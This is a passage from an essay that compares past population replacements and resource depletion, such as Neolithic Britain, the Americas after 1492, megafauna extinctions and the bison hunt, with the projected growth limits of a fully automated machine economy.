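*Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* (2026) examined 30 people from 12 burial sites in southwestern England and dated the population change to sometime between 3100 and 2550 BCE. The newcomers had about 20% European farmer ancestry, but they could have inherited it on the mainland, so it doesn't measure how many locals survived. At three of the sites, the newcomers buried their dead in tombs the earlier farmers had built.

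Archaeologists disagree about how the change happened. Armit and Reich (2021) offer two hypotheses in *The return of the Beaker Folk?*. Under "Beaker Colonisation", the people who brought the pottery caused the change, while under "Steppe Drift", people with ancestry from the eastern grasslands moved in more gradually. Many Britons of the time cremated their dead, which destroys DNA, so the change may look more sudden than it was.

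A difference in birth or death rates could have been enough. Suppose the newcomers began as 10% of the population and ended as 90%, and that the groups did not mix. The ratio of newcomers to locals then rose from 1:9 to 9:1, or 81-fold. If this took 550 years, or 22 generations, the newcomers needed

81^(1/22) ≈ 1.22

times as many surviving children as the locals in each generation. That is a large advantage, but possible without a massacre. If the change took only 200 years, they needed about 1.73 times as many, which would be hard to explain unless something was killing the locals or more newcomers kept arriving.

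Disease might have contributed to the replacement. Geneticists have found plague bacteria in British skeletons about 4,000 years old, but these people died centuries after the newcomers first arrived. Violence is also a possible cause. DNA can show which group left more descendants, but it usually can't show why.

Farmers also replaced other farmers in France. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) found that people from southern France and Iberia had largely replaced the builders of one large tomb by 2900 BCE, several centuries before beakers reached the area. Farming populations across much of northwestern Europe were shrinking at the time, so the newcomers may have moved into land that was already emptying.

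Neither change was a transition in Hanson's sense, because both the old and the new populations already farmed. Near-complete replacement can evidently happen without a new growth mode, so we can't assume that a new growth mode caused it in the other cases.

### The Americas after 1492

The native population of the Americas fell much faster than any population is known to have fallen in the earlier cases. *The Origin of Amerindians* puts it at about 80 million in 1492 and 8 million by 1552, which would mean the population halved about every 18 years. The paper mentions these figures only in passing, and they are very uncertain. Other estimates for 1492 range from under 10 million to over 100 million.

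Mexico has better records. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle et al., 2002) reports that 5 to 8 million people died in the smallpox epidemic that arrived during Cortés's campaign. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* (2024) puts this at a fifth to a third of the population. Epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million, so more people may have died of disease under Spanish rule than during the conquest.

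European diseases may not have caused the later epidemics. Acuna-Soto and colleagues suspect a local fever carried by rodents and made worse by drought. Geneticists have since found *Salmonella* bacteria, which can cause a typhoid-like fever, in victims of the 1545 outbreak, so the cause is still in dispute.

*The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (2022) describes two explanations for the wider collapse of native populations. The more popular one is that native people had no inherited resistance to diseases that Europeans had lived with for centuries. The other gives more weight to war, killings, poor sanitation, ruined infrastructure and falling birth rates. These causes probably made one another worse. People who had lost their homes or food supply were more likely to die of an infection, and survivors had fewer children when their communities had broken down.

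Ancestry is a poor guide to how much an earlier population lost. The conquest of Mexico killed millions of people within a lifetime and left the survivors under foreign rule. Yet Mexicans today get roughly half their ancestry from Native Americans, on average, because relatively few Spaniards settled there and many had children with local women. Judged by DNA alone, the conquest would look gentler than the arrival of farmers in Europe.

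Some small societies avoided regular contact with outsiders until recently. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, counted 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. These epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, about 94 per epidemic, in societies that often had only a few hundred members. Death rates fell with time after first peaceful contact.

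More than 50 isolated societies remained in the region in 2015, some of them living mainly by foraging. Since 1987, Brazil's policy has been to leave such groups alone unless they are in danger, but illegal loggers and miners still enter their land. Their survival now depends largely on whether a much stronger society chooses to protect them and can control its own members.

### Who took part and who survived

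| Earlier population | How long replacement took | Evidence of violence | How much survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | At least 5,000 years in Europe | Little, and hard to interpret | 2–3% of ancestry outside Africa |
| European foragers | About 3,000 years from the Balkans to Denmark | Massacres, mostly of farmers | About 20% of farmers' ancestry |
| Southern African foragers and herders | Many centuries, and never complete | Unclear from DNA | Varying ancestry, and living communities |
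| Britain's first farmers | Probably a few centuries | Unclear from DNA | About 10% of ancestry |
| Native Americans | Worst losses within about a century | Extensive, alongside disease | About half of Mexican ancestry, and many living peoples |

Modern humans and Europe's first farmers expanded from small populations and supplied most of the ancestry of later populations, as Hanson's critic said. Farming in the Near East fits Hanson's description better, because several groups adopted it. Hanson was also right that sudden extermination was not the usual pattern, at least before 1492.

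The cases also fit his view that replacement became less complete with each transition. Correcting his farming figure makes the trend less smooth but does not reverse it.

But much of what survived of earlier populations came through mixed families, and people can't have children with AI systems. The closest equivalent is learning to use AI, as some European foragers learned to farm. Those foragers could keep their land and leave descendants, but farming still needed people to do it.

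## Whether past expansions used up their resources

Expanding populations sometimes used food, fuel and land faster than nature could replace them. Their expansions generally continued anyway, which gives little reason to expect scarcity to restrain a fast-growing machine economy. Some resources disappeared for good, including most of the world's largest animals. Britain used up much of its cheapest coal but later switched to other fuels. European bison recovered because people protected them. Other species and peoples often lost resources they had depended on.

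### The large animals

Many of the world's large mammals died out as modern humans spread. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) gives the losses among genera of mammals heavier than 44 kg.

| Continent | Genera lost | Share lost | When modern humans arrived | When most losses happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 of 48 | 21% | Evolved there | At least three in the last 11,700 years |
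| Eurasia | 9 of 26 | 35% | 48,000–40,000 years ago (Europe) | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 years ago |
| North America | 34 of 47 | 72% | 20,000–12,000 years ago | 13,500–11,500 years ago |
| South America | 50 of 60 | 83% | 16,000–8,000 years ago | 12,000–8,000 years ago |
| Australia | 14 of 16 | 88% | 65,000–44,000 years ago | 50,000–40,000 years ago |

The table counts a genus as lost if it vanished from that continent, even if it survived elsewhere. Horses, for example, died out in the Americas but not in Eurasia. The ranges for human arrival are wide because archaeologists still disagree about the dates.

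The biggest animals suffered the heaviest losses. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 species of land-dwelling plant-eaters that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Extinctions came later on islands, where people also arrived later. New Zealand's moas, which were giant flightless birds, disappeared about 600 years ago.

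### Hunting or climate

The climate was also changing during much of this period, as the last ice age reached its peak and ended. Svenning and colleagues argue that these changes can't explain the pattern. Large animals had survived earlier ice ages that were at least as severe. Relatives of the elephant, for example, had lived in North America for 16 million years. A harsh climate should also have wiped out many plants and small animals, but few died out.

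Spores from fungi that grow on dung provide a further test, because the amount in old mud shows roughly how many large plant-eaters lived nearby. In eastern North America the spores declined during a fairly mild period, before a sharp cold spell that some researchers blame for the extinctions. In Australia they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much.

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared extinctions country by country. The history of human settlement explained 64% of the variation in their severity, while the best model using only climate explained 20%. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the genomes of 139 surviving large species to estimate their past populations, and finds that 91% of these species also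 declined.

Much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams, several at Aarhus University in Denmark, and other researchers are less sure. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, notes that one recent modelling study blamed the climate and another blamed humans. Lemoine, who led the study that blamed humans, also co-wrote the review with Svenning. For South America, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the evidence inconclusive.

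Studies of what early Americans ate have strengthened the case for hunting as a cause of the extinctions. *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* (University of Alaska Fairbanks, July 2026) reports that a team led by Ben Potter and James Chatters examined animal bones from 50 sites and estimated that 83–88% of people's food came from mammoths, giant ground sloths and other very large plant-eaters. These animals were rare compared with rabbits, so people must have sought them out. The extinctions also moved south with the hunters, from about 13,300 years ago in Alaska to about 11,600 years ago in South America.

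Archaeology's *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* (2026) reports that the archaeologist Metin Eren disagrees. He argues that researchers can't yet tell whether people killed these animals or scavenged them. *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet* (2024) reported a chemical analysis of the bones of an infant who died in Montana about 13,000 years ago, during the Clovis period. The results suggested that the mother ate more mammoth than anything else. Eren replies that nobody could digest so much protein, and that she may have eaten maggots, which would leave a similar chemical trace.

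There is even less direct evidence in Australia. *Australia's First Peoples* re-examined a cut on a giant kangaroo's leg bone that researchers had taken as a sign of butchery, and found that someone had probably made it after the bone had dried out or fossilized.

But hunters could have caused the extinctions without killing many animals at a time. Mammoths and ground sloths bred slowly, so a few extra deaths a year could turn growth into decline. Suppose a population of a million shrinks by 1% a year. After 1,000 years it has

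1,000,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 43

animals left. Over any 25 years it shrinks by only 22%, so each generation of hunters might hardly notice. A thousand years is also a short time in the fossil record, which would explain why archaeologists have found so few kill sites. People were probably the main cause of the losses overall, though climate change may well have made some species easier to finish off.

### Why people destroy what they live on

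A hunter who spares an animal may leave it for someone else to kill. Lecture notes from the University of Leicester describe the same problem in fishing. Everyone would gain if all the fishers held back, but no one gains by holding back alone. Economists call this situation open access.

The standard model, which William & Mary's *The Gordon Schaefer Model* works through for a fishery, has an equation for growth and another for the harvest:

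growth per year = r × S × (1 − S ÷ K)

harvest per year = q × E × S

S is the number of animals, and K is the most that the land or sea can support. r is the growth rate when animals are few and food is plentiful. E is the number of hunters, and q is the share of the animals that one hunter kills in a year. The number of animals grows fastest when S is half of K.

If an animal sells for p and a hunter could earn w in another job, hunting pays as long as p × q × S is greater than w. New hunters keep joining until it no longer pays, so the number of animals settles at

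S = w ÷ (p × q)

Better technology raises q, and a more valuable product raises p. Either change leaves fewer animals.

*Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor 2011), a study of the American bison, provides figures for an example. The Great Plains could support about 15 million bison, and their intrinsic growth rate, r, was about 0.2. A hide sold for about $3, and a hunter could earn about $600 a year as a cattle hand, so he needed 200 hides a year to break even. Suppose that better rifles let each hunter kill five times as many animals from a herd of the same size.

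| | Old rifles | Better rifles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bison one hunter kills in a year | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Number of bison when hunters break even | 10 million | 2 million |
| Bison killed each year | 667,000 | 347,000 |
| Number of hunters | About 3,300 | About 1,700 |

In the long run, the better rifles leave a fifth as many bison and half as many jobs. But in the first year, each hunter can kill 1,000 bison and make $3,000, so hunting seems more profitable than ever and newcomers rush in. Fissel and Gilbert (2010) find the same pattern in fishing, where better equipment attracts investment just when the industry needs less of it. This can cause a series of booms and busts.

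### The American bison

North America had 25–30 million bison in the sixteenth century. Settlers took more than 100 years to remove those east of the Mississippi, and 10–15 million remained on the Great Plains in 1865. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison lived there.

Taylor traces the slaughter to a new way of tanning. Until about 1870, nobody could cheaply turn bison hides into leather, and a hide taken outside the winter months was almost worthless. Then tanners in England and Germany found a method, and factories wanted the tough leather for machine belts, so p in the model jumped. The United States exported about six million bison hides between 1871 and 1883, and Taylor estimates that hunters killed almost nine million bison to supply them. Hunters wasted many of the animals, particularly at first. One army officer estimated that every hide shipped in 1871 represented five dead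 bison.

A crew of four could take in about $4,500 a month, compared with $200 in combined wages elsewhere. In a simple model where bison become steadily harder to find as their numbers fall, the crew could have covered those wages even after a 95% decline, not counting ammunition and wagons. But bison gathered in herds, so a crew that found a herd could kill dozens in a day even when few herds were left.

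The price of bison hides barely changed during the hunt, from $3.93 in 1871 to $3.34 in 1883, because cattle hides were a good substitute and the world market for them was huge. If bison leather had been irreplaceable, the large supply of hides would have lowered the price and slowed the hunt. Later, scarcity would have raised the price and given someone a reason to protect the remaining animals, though it would also have attracted hunters. Because leather buyers could use cattle hides instead, they didn't need the bison to survive.

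The hunters could have taken nearly as many hides without destroying the herds. By Taylor's figures, the plains could have supplied up to 750,000 bison a year indefinitely, or 9.75 million over those 13 years. But the market reacted within months, faster than lawmakers did. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to limit the killing, but President Grant let it lapse without signing it.

### Resources saved by rules

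Almost all of today's American bison descend from five small herds that ranchers and others captured as the animals grew scarce. Owners could protect their own bison better than anyone could protect the wild ones. Yellowstone National Park also established a herd in the early 1890s.

Europe's bison came just as close to extinction. The last wild ones died in the 1920s, and only about 50 remained in captivity. Breeders later returned some to the wild, and governments protected them from hunting. Svenning and colleagues report that European bison and beaver populations have both grown more than 160-fold since the early 1960s, though from very low numbers.

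They credit greater public tolerance of large animals and don't single out any law. Tolerance had also become easier, since few Europeans still needed beaver fur or bison meat. Such recoveries are most common in rich countries. Worldwide, about 47% of mammal species weighing 10 kg or more are threatened.

Whales needed legal protection even after a substitute for their oil had appeared. Kerosene replaced whale oil in many lamps from the 1860s, but whalers found new buyers in the soap and margarine industries. With steamships and explosive harpoons, whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. Most commercial whaling stopped only after an international ban took effect in 1986, and several humpback populations have since recovered.

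### British coal

In the 1860s, members of Parliament worried that Britain might run out of coal and lose its industrial lead. The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote a book on the question in a single summer, according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

Jevons, in *The Coal Question* (1865), did not expect the coal to run out suddenly. He called the mines "literally inexhaustible", because nobody could get to the bottom of them. But miners would have to dig deeper, which would make coal more expensive, while other countries still had plenty near the surface. Britain burned about 83.6 million tons in 1861, and its consumption was growing 3.5% a year. A century of such growth would bring it to

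83.6 million × 1.035¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.6 billion tons a year

Jevons thought this was impossible and concluded that growth would have to slow. Two royal commissions later treated the figure as a forecast and dismissed his argument when consumption fell short of it. According to the preface to the third edition of his book, published in 1906, they had misunderstood him.

British coal production peaked in 1913 at a little under 300 million tons a year. Oil, natural gas and nuclear power later replaced most of it, and Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Jevons was right that coal use couldn't keep growing at the same rate, and Britain did lose its industrial lead, though coal was only one of the reasons. But he underestimated substitutes. He had considered petroleum but thought its supply too limited and uncertain. The industrial economy kept growing, while the number of people working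 in Britain's coal mines fell from more than a million in 1920 to almost none today.

### The bet on metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would not become more expensive. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they put $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

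The $1,000 basket lost $576 of its value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) shows that between the two years, the average prices of tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. Copper became cheaper partly because of a new way of extracting it, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet*.

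Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. Ehrlich's average gain would have been 12.8%. When Our World in Data looked at each metal separately by calendar decade, the two men would have won about equally often.

The terms of the bet favoured Ehrlich, however. A price can rise by more than 100% but can't fall by more than 100%. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, Ehrlich gains $200 on the first and loses only $100 on the second. He could therefore expect to make money even if prices moved up and down with no long-run trend. The 99 periods also overlap heavily, so they contain only about ten separate tests.

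Metal prices have changed little since 1900, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that only copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980, after inflation. This supports Simon's view that people respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes.

Metals are an easy case, though. Unlike wild bison and mammoths, metals such as copper can be recycled, and they come from mines whose owners profit from looking after them.

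### What happened on Rapa Nui

The best-known story of a society that used up its resources is about Rapa Nui, or Easter Island. According to this story, about 15,000 people cut down the island's trees and then fell into famine, war and cannibalism. Only 10–20% of them were supposedly left by the end of the 1600s.

In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues tested whether Rapa Nui's population had collapsed, using DNA from 15 islanders who were probably all born before the 1860s. A population crash leaves traces in the survivors' descendants, because they inherit their DNA from fewer ancestors. The researchers simulated many possible histories of the island's population and compared the results with the real genomes. Histories in which the population fell by half or more in the 1600s did not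 fit. The best match was a small population that grew steadily, by less than 0.3% a year, from the first settlement until the 1860s.

A smaller decline remains possible, and the island did lose its trees. People cut them down, and the rats that came with the settlers probably contributed to the loss. Without wood for large canoes, the islanders could no longer make long voyages. But they found other ways to live, and early European visitors estimated their population at 1,500 to 3,000.

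Outsiders later caused the catastrophe on Rapa Nui. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped about a third of the population. Smallpox followed, and only about 110 people remained. Rapa Nui is therefore a good example of the harm a stronger society can do to a weaker one, rather than of a society that destroyed itself.

### Who benefits from a substitute

The people who hunted mammoths had other things to eat. Archaeology's *What Happened to South America's Megafauna?* reports that extinct large animals made up more than 80% of the bones at 15 of 20 South American sites. The researchers think people there began to eat smaller animals regularly only after the large ones had gone. Other species could not switch foods so easily. Sabre-toothed cats and dire wolves also died out, along with several large scavenging birds and some of the dung beetles that had lived off the big plant-eaters.

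On the Great Plains, leather buyers could use cattle hides instead, and ranchers put cattle where the bison had grazed. But the Lakota, Cheyenne and other Plains nations had relied on bison for meat, clothing and tents. The slaughter was only one reason they lost their independence. Lakota resistance had kept most hide hunters away from the northern herd, and the hunters moved in after the army defeated the Lakota. Without bison, though, people on the reservations could not return to their old way of life, and many came to depend on government rations.

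Some Americans of the time described this as inevitable, although the government could have limited the hunt. General James Carleton, who fought the Apache and Navajo, compared the fate of Native Americans to that of the mammoths (quoted in Cardini), which made the government's decisions sound like a law of nature. The people who lost most from the hunt had no vote in Congress.

A machine economy might switch resources even more easily than the leather trade did. Machines can run on electricity from many sources, and they don't need farmland, fresh food or breathable air. They could carry on even if their growth damaged these things, for which people have no substitute. Physical limits such as waste heat might eventually stop the machines too, though perhaps long after people had run short of what they need.

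## How far a machine economy could grow before resources ran short

Even a machine economy would need energy, metal and room for its factories. It could probably use about a hundred times as much energy as people do today before heat or land became a serious limit on Earth. If its energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in under seven years. This assumes machines that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, and nobody has built such machines yet.

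### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Building more factories adds little output today without more workers to run them. If AI-directed robots could do the work, factories could produce their own workforce, and each round of growth would speed up the next. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, divides this process into three stages.

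| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | People, following instructions from AI | About a tenfold rise in output |
| Robot factories | Robots that can build more robots and factories | Doubling about once a year |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that copy themselves | Doubling in days or weeks |

The tenfold rise comes from multiplying three guesses. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and office workers who lost their jobs to AI might double the number of manual workers. The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so their number could hardly double this way. Without the extra manual workers, output would rise about sixfold.

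For the second stage, Forethought compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, which suggests that factories could copy themselves in two years. AI management might shorten this to a year or less. A second method, estimating how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost, also gives about a year. By comparison, the most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

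Both methods rely on today's prices. A robot that replaces well-paid workers can repay its cost in months, but once robots were plentiful, an hour of labour would be worth much less.

The third stage is the most speculative. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so complicated things can copy themselves that fast. But a machine economy would also have to copy things that animals can't make, such as chip factories. Forethought also extrapolates from how costs fall as production rises. This gives a doubling time between a few days and less than a second by the time Earth holds as many robots as it can power. No factory could copy itself in a second, so the extrapolation must fail at some point.

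### Calculating the fastest possible growth

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimated the second stage in more detail in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder calculated the Von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it reinvests everything it produces. The calculation uses US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, and data on the equipment each sector needs.

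A made-up economy with only steelworks and machine factories shows how the calculation works. Suppose that:

- each new machine contains 2 tonnes of steel;
- a steelworks needs a quarter of a machine for every tonne it makes in a year;
- a machine factory needs one machine for every machine it makes in a year;
- a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

The factories need 100 machines and 200 tonnes of steel to make 100 new machines a year. The steelworks need another 50 machines to make that steel. So 150 machines produce 100 new ones a year, of which 15 replace machines that wear out and the other 85 add to the total.

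growth rate = 85 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.57 a year

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.2 years

The economy grows this fast only if a third of its machines are in the steelworks. If 120 of the 150 were there, the other 30 could make only 30 new machines a year. Half of those would replace worn-out ones, so the economy would grow by 10% a year until a smaller share of the machines was in the steelworks.

With 398 sectors, the same sum becomes

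x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists what each sector produces. Ax is what the sectors use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and Kx is all the equipment they need. A computer finds the growth rate, g, at which everything balances and every sector produces something.

Binder then added the costs that a real economy would face. Each row of this table includes the costs in the rows above it.

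| Costs included | Doubling time with today's working hours | Running day and night, with stops for maintenance | Running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Buildings and equipment take time to arrive | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
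| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two columns. The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on how fast the economy doubles. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would still double in about two years at today's working hours, before counting delays and consumption. A rougher version of the calculation gives an average doubling time of 1.3 years for 16 industrial countries, with Germany the slowest at 1.8 years.

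These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine factories, like the earlier example with too many machines in the steelworks. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that after full automation, energy production would take about four years to double the first time and roughly half as long to double again.

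The calculation assumes no new technology beyond the automation itself, so real growth could be faster. But it also assumes that machines can do every job in the supply chain. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, says that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables are good evidence of how quickly factories could multiply once they no longer need workers, but no evidence of when that could happen.

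### Ores and oil

Forethought, like the economist Julian Simon, expects substitutes and better mining to keep shortages from limiting growth. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that people spent most of history at the limit of what the land could feed. Machines don't need food, so that particular limit wouldn't apply to them.

Metals would probably slow a machine economy only slightly. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper is scarcer. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would require mining about that much again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy ten times today's size would have to mine ore containing about 0.15% copper, using 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.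 Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though the wires would be thicker.

Oil would run short much sooner. Companies could recover about 1,500 billion more barrels. Doubling the economy's stock of buildings and machines would take 700–1,000 billion, and a fivefold increase would take 2,500–3,500 billion. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, which repeats this estimate, noted that companies already make oil from coal and natural gas. There is enough coal for a much larger economy, but burning it would badly damage the climate.

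In Binder's model, running nearly everything on electricity instead slows growth but does not stop it. The doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.5 with solar panels and batteries at the prices expected for 2030, or to 1.4 with nuclear power. The solar and nuclear figures do not include construction delays.

### Land and waste heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. After six doublings, energy use would be

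20 × 2⁶ = 1,280 terawatts

or about 1.1% of the sunlight. That sounds small, but it would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added so far.

Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, its average temperature is about 255 kelvin, or −18°C. If machines add a share s to the heat from sunlight, the direct warming is roughly

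255 × ((1 + s)^(1/4) − 1)

For s = 1.1%, this is 0.7°C. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and such effects might eventually bring the total to around 2°C.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because much of the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. A panel that converts 25% of this and then loses a fifth to dust, heat and wiring delivers 40 watts per square metre. The table shows how much heat the machines would add if none of their energy came from sunlight, and how much area they would need if all of it did.

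| Doublings | Energy use | Heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Direct warming | Area of solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.02% | 0.01°C | 0.5 million km², about the size of Spain |
| 3 | 160 TW | 0.13% | 0.1°C | 4 million km² |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 1.1% | 0.7°C | 32 million km², slightly more than Africa |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 4.3% | 2.7°C | 128 million km², most of the world's land |
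| 10 | 20,480 TW | 17% | 10°C | 512 million km², the whole surface of Earth |

Growth on Earth would therefore become difficult after six to ten doublings, whichever energy source the machines used. Solar power stations in orbit would save land, but any energy they beamed down would still become heat on Earth.

Six doublings would take longer than six years, because the early ones are slow. In Binder's fastest version of the transition, which has no construction delays and holds consumption at today's level, the first three take 4.9 years. Three more at nearly full speed would bring the total to almost eight years.

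Forethought's estimate of how many robots Earth could support looks too high, given how much land the solar panels would need. It assumes 100 trillion humanoid robots running on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, or 10,000 terawatts. Panels producing that much power would cover about half of Earth's surface, and people would run short of farmland well before the panels covered that much.

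### Objections and replies

A common objection is that the economy needs customers. *The Autofac Era*, a scenario about an automated future, argues that without many human consumers the economic system would collapse, leaving no money to fund AI. In the scenario, governments prevent this by paying everyone an income.

In Binder's fast-growing economy, however, factories mostly make equipment and materials for other factories, and few consumer goods. Someone still has to want the growth, and private investors might stop building if they expected nobody to buy the final product. A government that wanted weapons would not need such buyers, and neither would an AI system with its own use for the factories. The objection about lack of demand is therefore strongest for an economy run for profit.

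Another objection is that factories and power stations take years to build. The model already includes average delays of a month for equipment and six months for buildings. Companies have built large factories quickly, such as Tesla's in Shanghai, which took 168 days. If building materials took two years on average to become useful, the doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 years. Permits could cause longer delays, particularly for the first projects, and a government could refuse to grant them.

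Economists also expect returns to fall as new ideas become harder to find. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, answers that the calculation assumes no research. An economy that can build its own workers can grow by building more of them. This is a good defence of yearly doubling, but Forethought's third stage needs new technology, so its doubling times of days or weeks could be much harder to reach.

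Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. That assumes they could all learn the remaining task. Growing 20-fold is also only a little over four doublings, so a few tasks that AI couldn't do could halt growth before limits on heat or land did. Binder expects AI to have learned those tasks by then.

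The record since the 1960s more directly challenges the prediction that AI will cause explosive growth. World output grew by over 5% a year in that decade but by about 3% a year in the 2010s, even though computers had spread almost everywhere by then. The sceptic in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk about AI and growth, similarly argues that earlier transformative technologies arrived without explosive growth.

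Binder's explanation is that all of those technologies still needed people to run them, so we consume about four-fifths of what we produce and spend most of the rest replacing things that wear out. Slower population growth explains part of the decline, as we would expect if a shortage of workers limited growth. The slowdown is good evidence that partial automation doesn't produce explosive growth, but it provides little evidence about full automation, which has never happened.

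### Why restraint might not last

People could decide not to let a machine economy grow this fast. Binder thinks such a decision would be very hard to keep to. If one country banned the robots, another could build them and become far richer within a few years. Suppose two countries start level and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first is larger by a factor of

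e^(0.8 × 2) ÷ e^(0.4 × 2) ≈ 2.2

If machine economies doubled every year, a country that started two years late would face a rival four times its size. Both countries might prefer slower growth, but neither could safely slow down alone. An agreement to slow down would be easiest while only a few countries could make the necessary chips and robots, because those countries could monitor one another and limit the supply.

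*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) takes this kind of race to its extreme in a model of space colonization. Colonists land at a star, use its resources to build ships, and send them on to other stars. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, so whoever arrives first gets it. The colonists differ in what they want, but after a long enough race, the ones at the front are those who moved fastest.

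Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 ships. At a moderate speed, one in 100 survives the trip, and the colony founds ten more. A rival might fly so fast that only one ship in 1,000 survives. It founds just one colony, but it gets there first. As long as colonists at the front have ships to spare, some of them can sacrifice the spare ships for more speed and pull ahead. This continues until

ships launched ÷ ships needed for one to survive = 1

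By then they have nothing left over for comfort, art or a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. As with the bison hunters, a colonist who spares a resource may just leave it for someone else.

An agreement could prevent this only if it began early. In Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the society near Earth can control colonists while it is still growing and inventing quickly, because it can send richer and better-equipped ships after anyone who breaks the rules. Once technology stops improving, nobody can catch colonists who already have a long lead and travel at close to the speed of light. Hanson claimed only that there was at least a 5% chance of his assumptions fitting at least 5% of our descendants.

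*Space races* questions how strongly colonisation would select for recklessness. If ships could cross very long distances in one trip, there would be few generations of colonists, and so less opportunity for the most reckless to take over. A united civilisation would also lose very little by colonising more slowly. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one ten-billionth of the available resources out of reach each year, so even a thousand-year delay would forfeit only one ten-millionth. Rivals would still hurry, because each could lose whole galaxies to the other.

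The race into space might not relieve the pressure on Earth either. Hanson's model suggests that colonists would not leave the solar system until growth there had slowed, and by then they would have used whatever allowed them to grow quickly. They might have to give up almost nothing to spare Earth's sunlight, but in a close race even a small sacrifice could be a reason not to.

### Power and chips in 2026

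Today's AI companies are far from these limits. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, an average of roughly 0.05 terawatts. Six doublings would bring that to about 3 terawatts, still well below the energy people use for everything else.

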